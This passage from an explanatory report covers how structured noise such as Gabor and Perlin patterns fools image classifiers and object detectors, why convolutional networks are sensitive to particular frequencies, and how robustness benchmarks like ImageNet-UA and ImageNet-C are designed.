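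When the strongest Gabor pattern fooled Inception v3, the network's answer was "window screen" 37.8% of the time. Another Gabor pattern was almost as harmful overall, but its most common wrong class, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the errors. Perlin noise has a clearer bias toward certain classes, with "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" often among the most frequent wrong answers. In the paper's opening example, a Perlin-like pattern changes the network's label for a tabby cat to "shower curtain", but with a probability of only 0.24, compared with 0.16 for "tabby".

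Resemblance explains some of the errors but not most. The errors from a typical pattern scatter over many classes, which is more consistent with a general disruption of the features the network uses.

### Object detection

The classifiers in these experiments give each photograph one label. YOLO v3, a 2018 object detector, draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Co and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images from COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object, using 1,000 random patterns each of Gabor, Perlin and white noise at an ε of 16.

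The main score was mean average precision, which combines how many of the objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Its maximum is 1. Under white noise, the score stayed around 0.34. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut it by half or more. Gabor noise did less damage on average but produced the lowest single score, 0.09.

Many patterns made the detector miss objects without making it report false ones. For people, the largest group in the dataset, Perlin noise sharply lowered recall (the share of real people that the detector finds), while precision (the share of detections that are correct) rose slightly. The noise caused both kinds of error for zebras. All the scores improved for backpacks, books and toasters, but Co and colleagues suspect this happened by chance because the test images contained so few of these objects.

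The experiment shows that the effect extends beyond ImageNet classifiers. But YOLO v3 is also a convolutional network trained on photographs, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of models.

### What a guided search adds

So far the tester has drawn the parameters at random. Co and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the effect of every untried setting and how uncertain each prediction is. The search next tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result found.

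For attacks on one image at a time, this saves a lot of queries. With at most 100 queries per image, the search over Perlin parameters fooled Inception v3 on 91.6% of the photographs that it had originally classified correctly, after 7.0 queries on average. Random draws reached the same 91.6% when allowed 1,000 attempts, with an expected 36.3 draws per success. The results for Gabor noise were 83.1% with 9.8 queries, against 86.1% with 62.2 draws. (The main text of the paper gives the searched Gabor rate as 78.3%, but the full table has 83.1%, which also fits a later remark that both rates stayed above 83%.)

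The average of 7.0 queries leaves out the failures. If each failure used all 100 queries, the average over all images was about 15. The average of 36.3 is high mainly because of images that few patterns fool. An image that only 1 in 1,000 patterns can fool counts as 1,000 in the average, while one that half the patterns fool counts as 2. The search also had access to the network's class probabilities, whereas a random draw needs only the final label.

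Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased the success rate with Perlin noise only to 92.8%, so textures of this family seem not to work on the remaining images. A competing attack that searches over all pixels had a success rate of only 36.7% with 100 queries but 96.9% with 10,000.

The search adds much less when the goal is one pattern for all images. Co and colleagues optimised patterns on sets of 50 to 500 photographs and tested them on the usual 5,000. The resulting Perlin patterns caused errors on 70.2% to 72.9% of images, and the Gabor patterns on 57.6% to 62.4%. The best of the 1,000 random patterns reached 73.2% for Perlin and 61.8% for Gabor. Bayesian optimisation needed up to 100 evaluations to find a pattern in roughly the top 2% of the random Perlin draws, but 100 random draws have an 87% chance of including one that good. A tester who wants a strong universal pattern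 can therefore draw 100 at random and keep the one that causes the most errors.

### Other textures

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) tested Simplex and Worley noise on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget equivalent to an ε of about 12. Worley noise built from 100 points gave error rates of 63.4% on Inception v3, 62.1% on VGG-19 and 61.6% on ResNet-50. Two-dimensional Simplex noise gave 49.4%, 58.5% and 54.1% on the same networks. A fourth network, whose architecture came from an automated search, had lower error rates of 41.8% with Worley noise and 35.1% with Simplex noise.

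These results extend the finding to textures with no preferred direction. But they are poor evidence for the claim that these textures are stronger than Gabor and Perlin noise, because Yan and colleagues compared only one or a few settings of each. Their Gabor noise had a wavelength of 8 pixels, and the 2018 paper shows how much the result can depend on such choices. The order of the textures also changed with the dataset, with Worley noise doing more harm than Simplex noise on ImageNet but less on CIFAR-10.

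### Newer models and white noise

Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Large tests of these models under random noise use white noise, and it is doubtful how well their results apply to stripes.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel. They conclude that transformers based on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with captions, are more fragile than those trained on labelled images. The claim is based largely on rankings. Among eight models of the same size, the four CLIP-based ones fell 74 to 158 places in the accuracy ranking with noise added, while the other four rose. But the accuracy losses of the two groups overlapped, at 15 to 18 points for the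 CLIP-based models and 11 to 21 for the others.

Kim and colleagues' controlled experiment is more convincing. CLIP models usually divide pixel values by about 0.26, where many other transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as strong when it reaches a CLIP model. When they fine-tuned one CLIP-based model on photographs of pets, switching to the larger divisor raised its accuracy under noise from 76.3% to 87.2%. The smaller divisor would also amplify Gabor stripes, but the effect on errors could be much larger or smaller.

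Kim and colleagues also found that models with larger patches held up better, but this probably does not carry over to structured noise. They explain that a larger window averages out more of the noise. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, averaging 256 independent values reduces a standard deviation of 40 to 2.5. Averaging does almost nothing to a stripe wider than the patch, because the stripe shifts all the pixels in the same direction.

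The most recent results are for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten commercially hosted models on computer-drawn scenes about geometry and physics. It added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 40, more than three times the size of the white noise in the workshop paper. The largest loss of accuracy was 6.1 points, for Claude Opus 5, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points.

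This is good evidence that grain does little to these models on clean diagrams. Part of the stability is less impressive than it looks, because the weakest model started at only 38.7% and had little room to fall, since always giving the most common answer would score about 34% on the full test. More importantly, the grain Jawaid and colleagues used is white noise, which the older networks also handled far better than textures. In the 2018 paper, Inception v3 lost fewer than 5 points to white noise and about 27 to the median Gabor pattern.

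Neither study repeats the Gabor experiment, and no other work described so far runs it on CLIP-type models, vision-language models or DINO-type models, which learn from images without labels. The figures for 2014–2017 networks cannot replace a test on these models. Such a test would be practical, since trying 20 random Gabor patterns on 500 photographs would take about 10,000 queries per model, and Jawaid and colleagues sent each model 10,200 questions about grainy images.

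## Why are networks sensitive to these patterns?

A filter in a convolutional network responds much more strongly to stripes of the right width than to grain of the same size. In a simplified network without nonlinear steps, the most disruptive pattern is provably a regular wave. The most harmful frequency depends on the training data, and the proof does not identify it or show how many predictions will change. The evidence on both points comes from experiments, and much of it is correlational.

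### How one filter responds to noise

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Because this operation is linear, adding noise to the image changes the output by exactly the filter's response to the noise alone.

A 7 by 7 pixel filter in which every weight is 1/49 computes an average. If the noise at each pixel is independently +12 or −12, the average has a standard deviation of 12/√49, or about 1.7. A stripe wide enough to cover the whole window shifts the output by the full 12, which is seven times that standard deviation, although both patterns change each pixel by the same amount.

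A filter can also favour narrow stripes. Suppose the two columns on each side have weights of +1/49 and the three middle columns have weights of −1/49. White noise again gives an output with a standard deviation of 1.7, but a uniform shift of 12 now changes the output by only 1.7. Stripes that match the signs of the weights change it by the full 12.

The general rule for the variance of the filter's output is

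$$\sigma_{\text{out}}^2=\int |H(f)|^2\,S(f)\,df$$

where S(f) is the power spectrum of the noise and H(f) is the filter's frequency response, the factor by which it strengthens or weakens a wave of frequency f. The frequencies at which |H(f)| is large make up the filter's passband. White noise has most of its energy outside the passband, where the filter suppresses it, while noise with all its energy inside gets through. For the averaging filter the integral of |H(f)|² is 1/49, so white noise with a variance of 144 comes out with a variance of about 2.9, which is 1.7 squared.

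Small filters have wide passbands. A filter 7 pixels across cannot separate frequencies much closer together than 1/7 of a cycle per pixel, or 32 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The example Gabor pattern has most of its energy between 22 and 34 cycles, so it fits largely inside a single passband. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find an exact frequency.

### Why waves are the natural inputs of a convolution

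Shifting a wave sideways changes its phase but not its frequency. A convolution adds up shifted and weighted copies of its input, so it may change a wave's amplitude and phase but not its frequency. Any other pattern is a sum of waves, and the convolution scales each of them separately. For a fixed L2 norm, the largest response therefore comes from putting all the energy into the frequency with the highest gain.

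Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended this argument to whole stacks of layers. A colour image has three channels and later layers have many more, so the gain at each frequency f is a small matrix rather than one number. Stacking d layers multiplies the matrices for that frequency:

$$G_f = G_f^{(d)}\cdots G_f^{(2)}\,G_f^{(1)}$$

Because the stack of convolutions never mixes different frequencies, the input it amplifies most, its leading singular vector, is a single wave with its own strength and phase in each colour channel. This is also true with batch normalisation, which only rescales and shifts the channels at test time, and with a skip connection that adds a convolution's input to its output. If a layer moves its filters s pixels at a time, some waves become indistinguishable from one another, and the most amplified input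 may combine up to s² waves.

The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges and that the network has no activation functions. It also leaves out max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Real classifiers violate all these assumptions, so the theorem gives us reason to expect that trained networks are sensitive to waves, but doesn't prove it.

### Adding a single wave

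To test the prediction, Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave to every image and counted how many predictions changed. For ImageNet they chose one frequency and used it on four networks of the mid-2010s, with these results:

| Pattern and L∞ budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Random noise, 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
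| Single wave, 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Single wave, 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Best optimised universal perturbation, 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

On every network, the wave at a budget of 10 changed more than twice as many predictions as random noise at a budget of 20. It was also between two thirds and about three quarters as effective as the best universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for each architecture. Those optimised perturbations have much of their energy at the low and middle frequencies to which the networks are sensitive.

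Raising one pixel to its maximum changed almost no predictions on any dataset, while the strongest waves changed between 51% and 82% of predictions on CIFAR-10, depending on the network. The two perturbations have roughly comparable energy on the 32-pixel CIFAR images. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a wave of height 10 has an L2 norm of about 0.9 in each channel, and a change to one pixel has a norm of at most 1.

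Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a multilayer perceptron, a network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer and has no sliding filters. On most datasets it was not especially sensitive to any band of frequencies, and it resisted the waves better than the convolutional networks did. This supports the idea that convolution causes the sensitivity, although the two kinds of network differ in other ways.

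Convolution alone doesn't make a network sensitive, however. LeNet, a small convolutional network, changed 63.3% of its predictions on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, even though the wave was three times as high on MNIST. The theorem applies to both versions of LeNet, so the difference must come from the data and what the network learned.

The theorem also doesn't explain why sensitive frequencies cluster together. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the small size of the filters. They trained single layers of 3-by-3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, and the layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This matters for Gabor noise because it covers a range of neighbouring frequencies.

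### Patterns that disturb an early layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, worked from the inside of the network. They picked a hidden layer and computed the pattern that changes its output the most, without using the labels at all. For a small perturbation δ, the output of layer i changes by roughly J_i(x)δ. Here J_i(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix that contains the sensitivity of every output value to every pixel. The method maximises

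$$\sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty=\varepsilon$$

over a batch of images x_j. Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images and set q to 10, which gives the largest responses most of the weight.

They solved this with a version of the power method. The program multiplies the current pattern by the Jacobian to get the layer's responses, raises them to the ninth power, and multiplies by the transposed Jacobian to get a value for each pixel. It then sets each pixel to +ε or −ε, depending on the sign of that value, and repeats the process until the pattern settles. Storing the Jacobian for one VGG-19 layer and 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes the products by automatic differentiation instead.

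With an ε of 10, the best pattern changed 60% of VGG-19's predictions on the 50,000 validation images. The best patterns for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 changed 52% and 44%. In all three networks, the best pattern came from the earliest of the four layers the paper gives figures for.

The filter argument suggests why these early-layer patterns look like patches of stripes. A pattern produces large responses if it matches a high-gain filter in each neighbourhood, and many early filters detect edges at some orientation. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their patterns closely resemble images that other researchers had computed to excite GoogLeNet's edge-detecting units. They offered this as an interpretation and did not prove it.

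The linear theory predicts one wave over the whole image, so it doesn't explain the patchiness. The theory fixes the L2 norm and maximises the total response, while this method fixes the L∞ norm and favours the largest individual responses. The layer also has activation functions, so its sensitivities vary from place to place. A pattern can then produce a stronger response by switching between several effective local stripes, much as Gabor noise does when neighbouring kernels fall out of phase.

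A larger disturbance within a network does not always produce more wrong labels. In VGG-16, the pattern for one later layer had more than five times the amplification of the best early pattern, but it fooled slightly fewer images (50% against 52%). Khrulkov and Oseledets report that networks with larger amplification overall tend to be easier to fool. Their two VGG networks are an exception, as VGG-16 has the larger amplification at all four layers but the lower best fooling rate.

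### Fourier heat maps

A heat map of errors by frequency gives a broader picture than any single wave. Yin and colleagues produced one for each network as follows:

1. Choose a frequency, with i cycles across the image and j cycles down.
2. Generate the wave of that frequency with an L2 norm of 1.
3. Multiply it by a fixed strength v and by a random sign, and add it to a test image, treating each colour channel independently.
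4. Repeat this for many test images and record the error rate.
5. Colour the cell (i, j) according to the error rate, then move on to the next frequency.

The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map. For ImageNet, v was 15.7 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which corresponds to a wave about 25 units high on a scale of 0 to 255. This wave is considerably stronger than the budgets of 12 and 16 in the Gabor experiments. The published ImageNet maps stop at 31 cycles per image in each direction, so they omit waves finer than about 7 pixels.

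A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to every frequency on the map except the very lowest. Some of the waves cut its accuracy below 30%, and waves about 39 units high cut it below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. Training with Gaussian noise made the network more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network only on CIFAR-10, where it showed the same trade-off. Of the three ImageNet networks, the one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest area of low error around the centre of the map.

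Another experiment in the same paper suggests why ordinary training leaves networks sensitive to noise at so many frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the low frequencies were left and the photographs looked like blobs of colour. Models exceeded 50% with only the high frequencies, even though the remaining detail was almost invisible to people. All these frequencies contain information that helps with classification, so a network that learns to use them will lose accuracy when noise covers them.

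The results of the procedural-noise experiments fit the CIFAR-10 heat maps. Co and colleagues tested five networks, including a version of Inception ResNet v2 that had been through ensemble adversarial training, which uses attacks computed on several networks. This version had the highest correlation between the wavelength of a Gabor pattern and the error rate, at 0.90, and was also more susceptible to Perlin patterns with widely spaced bands. Co and colleagues suspect that the attacks in its training were mostly high-frequency, which would leave the network weakest against broad stripes. However, the evidence is a correlation in one network.

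Heat maps don't predict the response to every pattern. The network trained on fog-like noise became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog images was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network without that training. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

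### Reading sensitivity from the gradient

A heat map requires a separate test for every frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, get a similar profile from one gradient per image. They proved that the Fourier transform of the loss gradient is itself the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier components. If F(u,v) is that transform, and r(u,v) is the distance from zero frequency rounded to a whole number, the share of the sensitivity at frequency k is

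$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

This profile was averaged over 1,000 images per dataset. Networks trained normally on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and most sensitive to those in the middle. Inception v3's sensitivity was skewed towards low frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested, which extends the CIFAR-10 finding to ImageNet.

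The dataset had a large effect here too. Ordinary training made ResNet-50 sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

The measure gives relative shares, so a fragile network and a stable one can have identical profiles. It also adds up all the waves in a ring, and the ring at 50 cycles contains about five times as many waves as the ring at 10. A network equally sensitive to every wave would therefore have a profile that rises with frequency until the rings reach the edge of the spectrum. So a peak at middle frequencies does not by itself mean that a single wave there does the most damage.

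Krishnamachari and colleagues also changed the profile by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes sensitivity at unwanted frequencies. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks pushed towards low or middle frequencies became most vulnerable to waves in the same range. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing networks, because the researchers altered the sensitivity and the errors changed with it.

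### The frequencies that people use

People can recognise objects through much of the noise that makes these networks fail, so people and networks may rely on different frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort the same kinds of images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise restricted to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (the top frequency is double the bottom one).

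For each frequency band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%. They then fitted a curve to the seven thresholds to estimate the channel, their term for the range of frequencies that matters for recognition. The human channel was about one octave wide, as earlier studies had found for letters and simple gratings, and typically peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide.

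Noise inside a network's channel but outside the human channel will impair the network's recognition but not a person's. Broad stripes of perhaps 10 cycles per image are a likely example, since they are easy to see but do little to hide an object from people. But the 28-cycle Gabor pattern is close to the human peak, so it should also interfere with human recognition if it is strong enough.

The test images may partly explain the width of the networks' channels. They were grey photographs at a fifth of their normal contrast, unlike the images on which most of the networks were trained, and a network that already performs poorly on them may fail under noise it would otherwise tolerate. However, the heat maps, which came from ordinary colour photographs, are also consistent with a wide channel.

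Subramanian and colleagues found that the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in robustness to PGD among adversarially trained networks. Surprisingly, adversarial training increased robustness but made the channel even wider. Narrower, more human-like channels might still help, as the paper suggests, but this correlation does not directly support that.

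### Gabor-like filters or general fragility?

In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues hypothesize that networks are sensitive to Gabor noise because it resembles the filters they learn, but leave measurements of hidden-layer activity to future work. Khrulkov and Oseledets's results support this hypothesis indirectly, since the patterns they computed from early layers cause many errors.

VGG-19's sensitivity is hard to explain if the hypothesis means that the stripes match filters in the first layer. VGG-19 was the most sensitive of the networks to Gabor noise, yet its filters are only 3 by 3 pixels, too small to contain a patch of several stripes. Khrulkov and Oseledets got their best pattern for VGG-19 from a layer after four convolutions and two pooling steps, where each unit receives input from 16 by 16 pixels. The harm from even broader stripes must involve deeper layers. The hypothesis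 is more plausible if "Gabor-like filter" includes detectors that several layers form together.

A simpler explanation, that some networks are fragile under any disturbance, has some support. In the 2018 experiments, the networks with higher error on clean photographs were also more sensitive to the noise, and the same images tended to fail under both textures. But general fragility can't explain why ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to white noise and less sensitive to Gabor noise, or why one wave is so much more harmful than random noise with twice the budget. Fragility may affect how many images fail, while the structure of the noise affects how much disturbance reaches the later layers.

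### Does texture bias explain it?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) proposed that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by their surface texture. The test uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The shape bias is the share of these images that a viewer classifies by shape, and people score about 0.99. If networks depend on texture, adding a layer of artificial texture should confuse them.

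One version of this explanation is that the network mistakes the noise for the texture of another object. The evidence against this is that, for most patterns, the errors are not concentrated in any single class.

The scattered labels are also consistent with a second version of the texture explanation, in which the noise spoils the texture that the network needs without supplying a new one. Khrulkov and Oseledets saw something similar in VGG-19's probabilities for one image, where a stronger perturbation lowered the top class's probability until it was about equal to the runner-up's. Co and colleagues still consider texture bias an incomplete explanation because it doesn't explain why such small changes to a texture have such large effects.

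Texture and frequency may be partly the same explanation. Geirhos and colleagues created a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the texture of each photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training on this set shifted a network's sensitivity to lower frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues found that, across 76 networks, the three properties of the frequency channel explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. This second result is only a correlation, and neither result measures how shape bias affects errors under Gabor noise.

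The texture hypothesis is in dispute. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training gives networks a shape bias, but that their hidden units mostly detect low-level features useful for both shape and texture. This finding fits an explanation based on disrupted low-level features better than one based on a clean division between texture and shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original claim, based on experiments that suppress different features in a controlled way. Texture bias is therefore an uncertain basis for explaining sensitivity to Gabor noise.

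### Do these explanations cover transformers?

The theorem of Tsuzuku and Sato is not very informative about vision transformers. The first step of a standard transformer, which turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of numbers, is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Under the theorem, the pattern that most disrupts such a convolution can be a mixture of up to 16², or 256, waves. Because a patch also has 256 pixels, this mixture can form any tile, repeated across the image with a gradual change of phase. Whether the most disruptive tile is striped depends on the learned weights. The theorem also does not cover the attention layers that follow.

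Krishnamachari and colleagues found that one vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, whereas the sensitivity of several convolutional networks tapered off at high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues included vision transformers among their 76 networks and found that the spatial-frequency channel was more than twice as wide as the human one across all the architectures. They also cite evidence that transformers trained on ImageNet rely on shape, as people do. If networks had wide channels only because they prefer texture, those transformers should have had narrower ones.

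The noise in that experiment was structured, since each sample had energy in only one band, but it had no preferred direction, and the images were grey and faint. The result makes it likely that the transformers available in 2023 were vulnerable to a wider range of textures than people are. It does not show how many errors Gabor noise would cause in them, and neither does the gradient profile, which contains only relative sensitivities.

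## How is a test suite built from structured perturbations?

A test suite applies several kinds of perturbation to the same photographs and combines the results into one score. Its designers choose the families of perturbation, set their strength, and either draw the patterns at random or optimise them against each network. They also need a rule about what a network may be trained on and a formula for the score. Each choice can change which network scores highest.

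The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, by Kang and colleagues, and the 2023 version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, both include Gabor noise and optimise their patterns against the network being tested. Other suites use perturbations that do not depend on the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of fifteen common corruptions such as blur and snow. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are more artificial than those in ImageNet-C, designed for models trained on web images.

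| | ImageNet-UA 2019 | ImageNet-UA 2023 | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the main score | 6 | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Strengths per family | 6 | 3 (1 in the main score) | 5 | 5 |
| Optimised against the network | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Classes | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Main score | mUAR | UA2 | mCE | Mean accuracy |
| Gabor noise | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Choosing families that differ

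A new family of perturbations adds little to a test suite if the same networks resist both it and the existing families. Kang and colleagues checked this by training networks against one attack and testing them against the others. Results were highly correlated among the attacks that limit an ordinary norm of the pixel changes. The Elastic and Fog attacks had low correlations with those attacks and with each other.

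In August 2019, OpenAI's summary of the work therefore recommended starting with four attacks: L1, a version of JPEG, Elastic and Fog. ImageNet-UA, as the 2019 paper defines it, adds two more:

- L1 limits the sum of all pixel changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot.
- JPEG alters the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store small blocks of an image.
- Elastic warps the image by moving pixels along a smoothed field of arrows.
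- Fog optimises the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of drawing cloud-like textures.
- Snow optimises the brightness and direction of the flakes.
- Gabor covers the image with optimised Gabor noise.

The suite excludes L∞ and L2 attacks because most defences are trained on them, and it is meant to measure robustness to attacks that a defence was not trained on.

The 2023 version keeps Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor. It drops L1, moves Fog to a set of eleven extra attacks, and adds four core attacks. Wood overlays rings made from concentric sine waves. Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Kaleidoscope covers the image with coloured polygons, and Pixel averages the colour within blocks. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight core attacks for their diversity and their effect on networks of different sizes.

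*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to measure this kind of redundancy. Two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. In ImageNet-C's early results, for example, seven networks' scores for Gaussian noise range from 80 to 107, and each network's score for shot noise (the random variation in how much light reaches each pixel) is within 2 points of its score for Gaussian noise.

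Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are all forms of grain, and together they make up a fifth of ImageNet-C's main score. The suite aims to represent disturbances that occur in real images, so that weight is reasonable if grain is common in practice. But the score then counts much the same ability three times. ImageNet-C's fog is its closest corruption to the textures in this report, and also uses the diamond-square algorithm, but without optimisation.

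### Setting the strength

Testing a defence over a narrow range of perturbation strengths can be misleading. Kang and colleagues attacked a network they had trained against large L2 perturbations. It seemed well defended against small Elastic distortions, but tests with larger ones showed that its L2 robustness did not transfer to Elastic attacks.

Distortion sizes also mean different things for different attacks. The 2019 benchmark sets them as follows:

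1. Find the smallest size to test. This is the largest distortion at which an adversarially trained network is still within 3 points of 87%, roughly what an ordinary network scores on clean photographs.
2. Find the largest size to test. This is the smallest distortion that either pushes an adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
3. Double the size repeatedly from the smallest to the largest. For Gabor noise this gives ten sizes, from 6.25 to 3,200.
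4. At each size, record the best accuracy reached by any reference network trained against that same attack. This is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
5. Choose the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the L∞ attack, by the sum of the absolute differences.

The reference networks are all ResNet-50s, trained on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. Kang and colleagues trained them at a range of distortion sizes, because the best defence against one size sometimes comes from training at another. The six chosen sizes give these reference accuracies, in per cent:

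| Attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (the target) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| L1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 404.8 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
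| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 |

There are 210 ways to pick six of the ten Gabor sizes. The chosen set is 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, and its accuracies differ from the L∞ row by 13.5 points in total. (By the rule in step 2 the range should have ended at 1,600, where the best reference network is already at 14.6%. The extra size makes no difference, because the procedure did not select it.)

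The matching works much less well for Fog, which differs from the L∞ row by 86.8 points. At Fog's strongest setting, the reference network still has 64.7% accuracy, far above the 25% cut-off. Stronger settings would presumably have hidden the objects from people as well. An attack's difficulty can match the L∞ curve only if the attack becomes hard for a trained network before it becomes hard for a person.

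Designers who check whether people can still recognise the objects also need to consider which network the attack targeted. According to OpenAI's summary, an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence. The same attack produces a milder image against an undefended network, so checking only those images would make the budget look safer than it is.

The 2023 version has a simpler scheme. Kaufmann and colleagues ran large sweeps to find effective step sizes, then picked low, medium and high distortion levels for each attack. The main score uses only the medium level, at which participants in a human study could still recognise the objects. The levels are not matched in difficulty across attacks, so "medium" Gabor noise may be harder or easier for a network than "medium" snow.

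ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five severities each, for 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity where they could. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

### Drawing patterns or optimising them

ImageNet-C estimates average performance over a set C of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an image and y its label. ImageNet-UA 2023 instead averages over attacks but takes the worst case within each:

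$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,A}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

The set $S_x^A$ contains every image that attack A can make from x within its budget, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier gets all of them right and 0 otherwise. PGD only approximates this minimum, so the measured accuracy may be higher than the true accuracy.

A sampled suite is easier to share than an optimised one. Hendrycks and Dietterich could publish ImageNet-C as a folder of finished images because every network gets the same ones. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so each noisy image also has slight compression damage. An optimised suite has to be distributed as code, and running it takes far more computation. For each photograph, ImageNet-C needs 75 predictions, while the main score of the 2023 ImageNet-UA takes 740 optimisation steps and the 2019 version takes 7,200 if every attack runs for 200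 steps.

The choice matters because it can reverse a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues scored the same ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on their own attacks, with and without optimisation. A low mCE is good, while a high percentage is good in the other two columns:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Attacks without optimisation | Optimised attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
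| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are ways of altering or blending the training images. The two adversarially trained networks have the worst results in the first two columns and the best in the third. This supports the claim in the paper's main text that ImageNet-C performance correlates with performance on the unoptimised attacks. The table's caption reads "optimised", evidently by mistake.

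How much optimisation adds depends on the perturbation family. In a separate experiment on 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Unoptimised snow left it at 74.8%, while optimised snow cut it to 3.1%. Gabor noise cut it to 47.7% without optimisation and 30.4% with it, and kaleidoscope cut it to 6.3% and 4.3%. The attacks in this experiment were probably weaker than those behind the main results, in which a ResNet-50 scores only 0.9% on Gabor noise. Still, the contrast fits what Co and colleagues found with random textures. A designer who can only use unoptimised perturbations will learn much more from Gabor noise than from snow.

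### Keeping the test out of training

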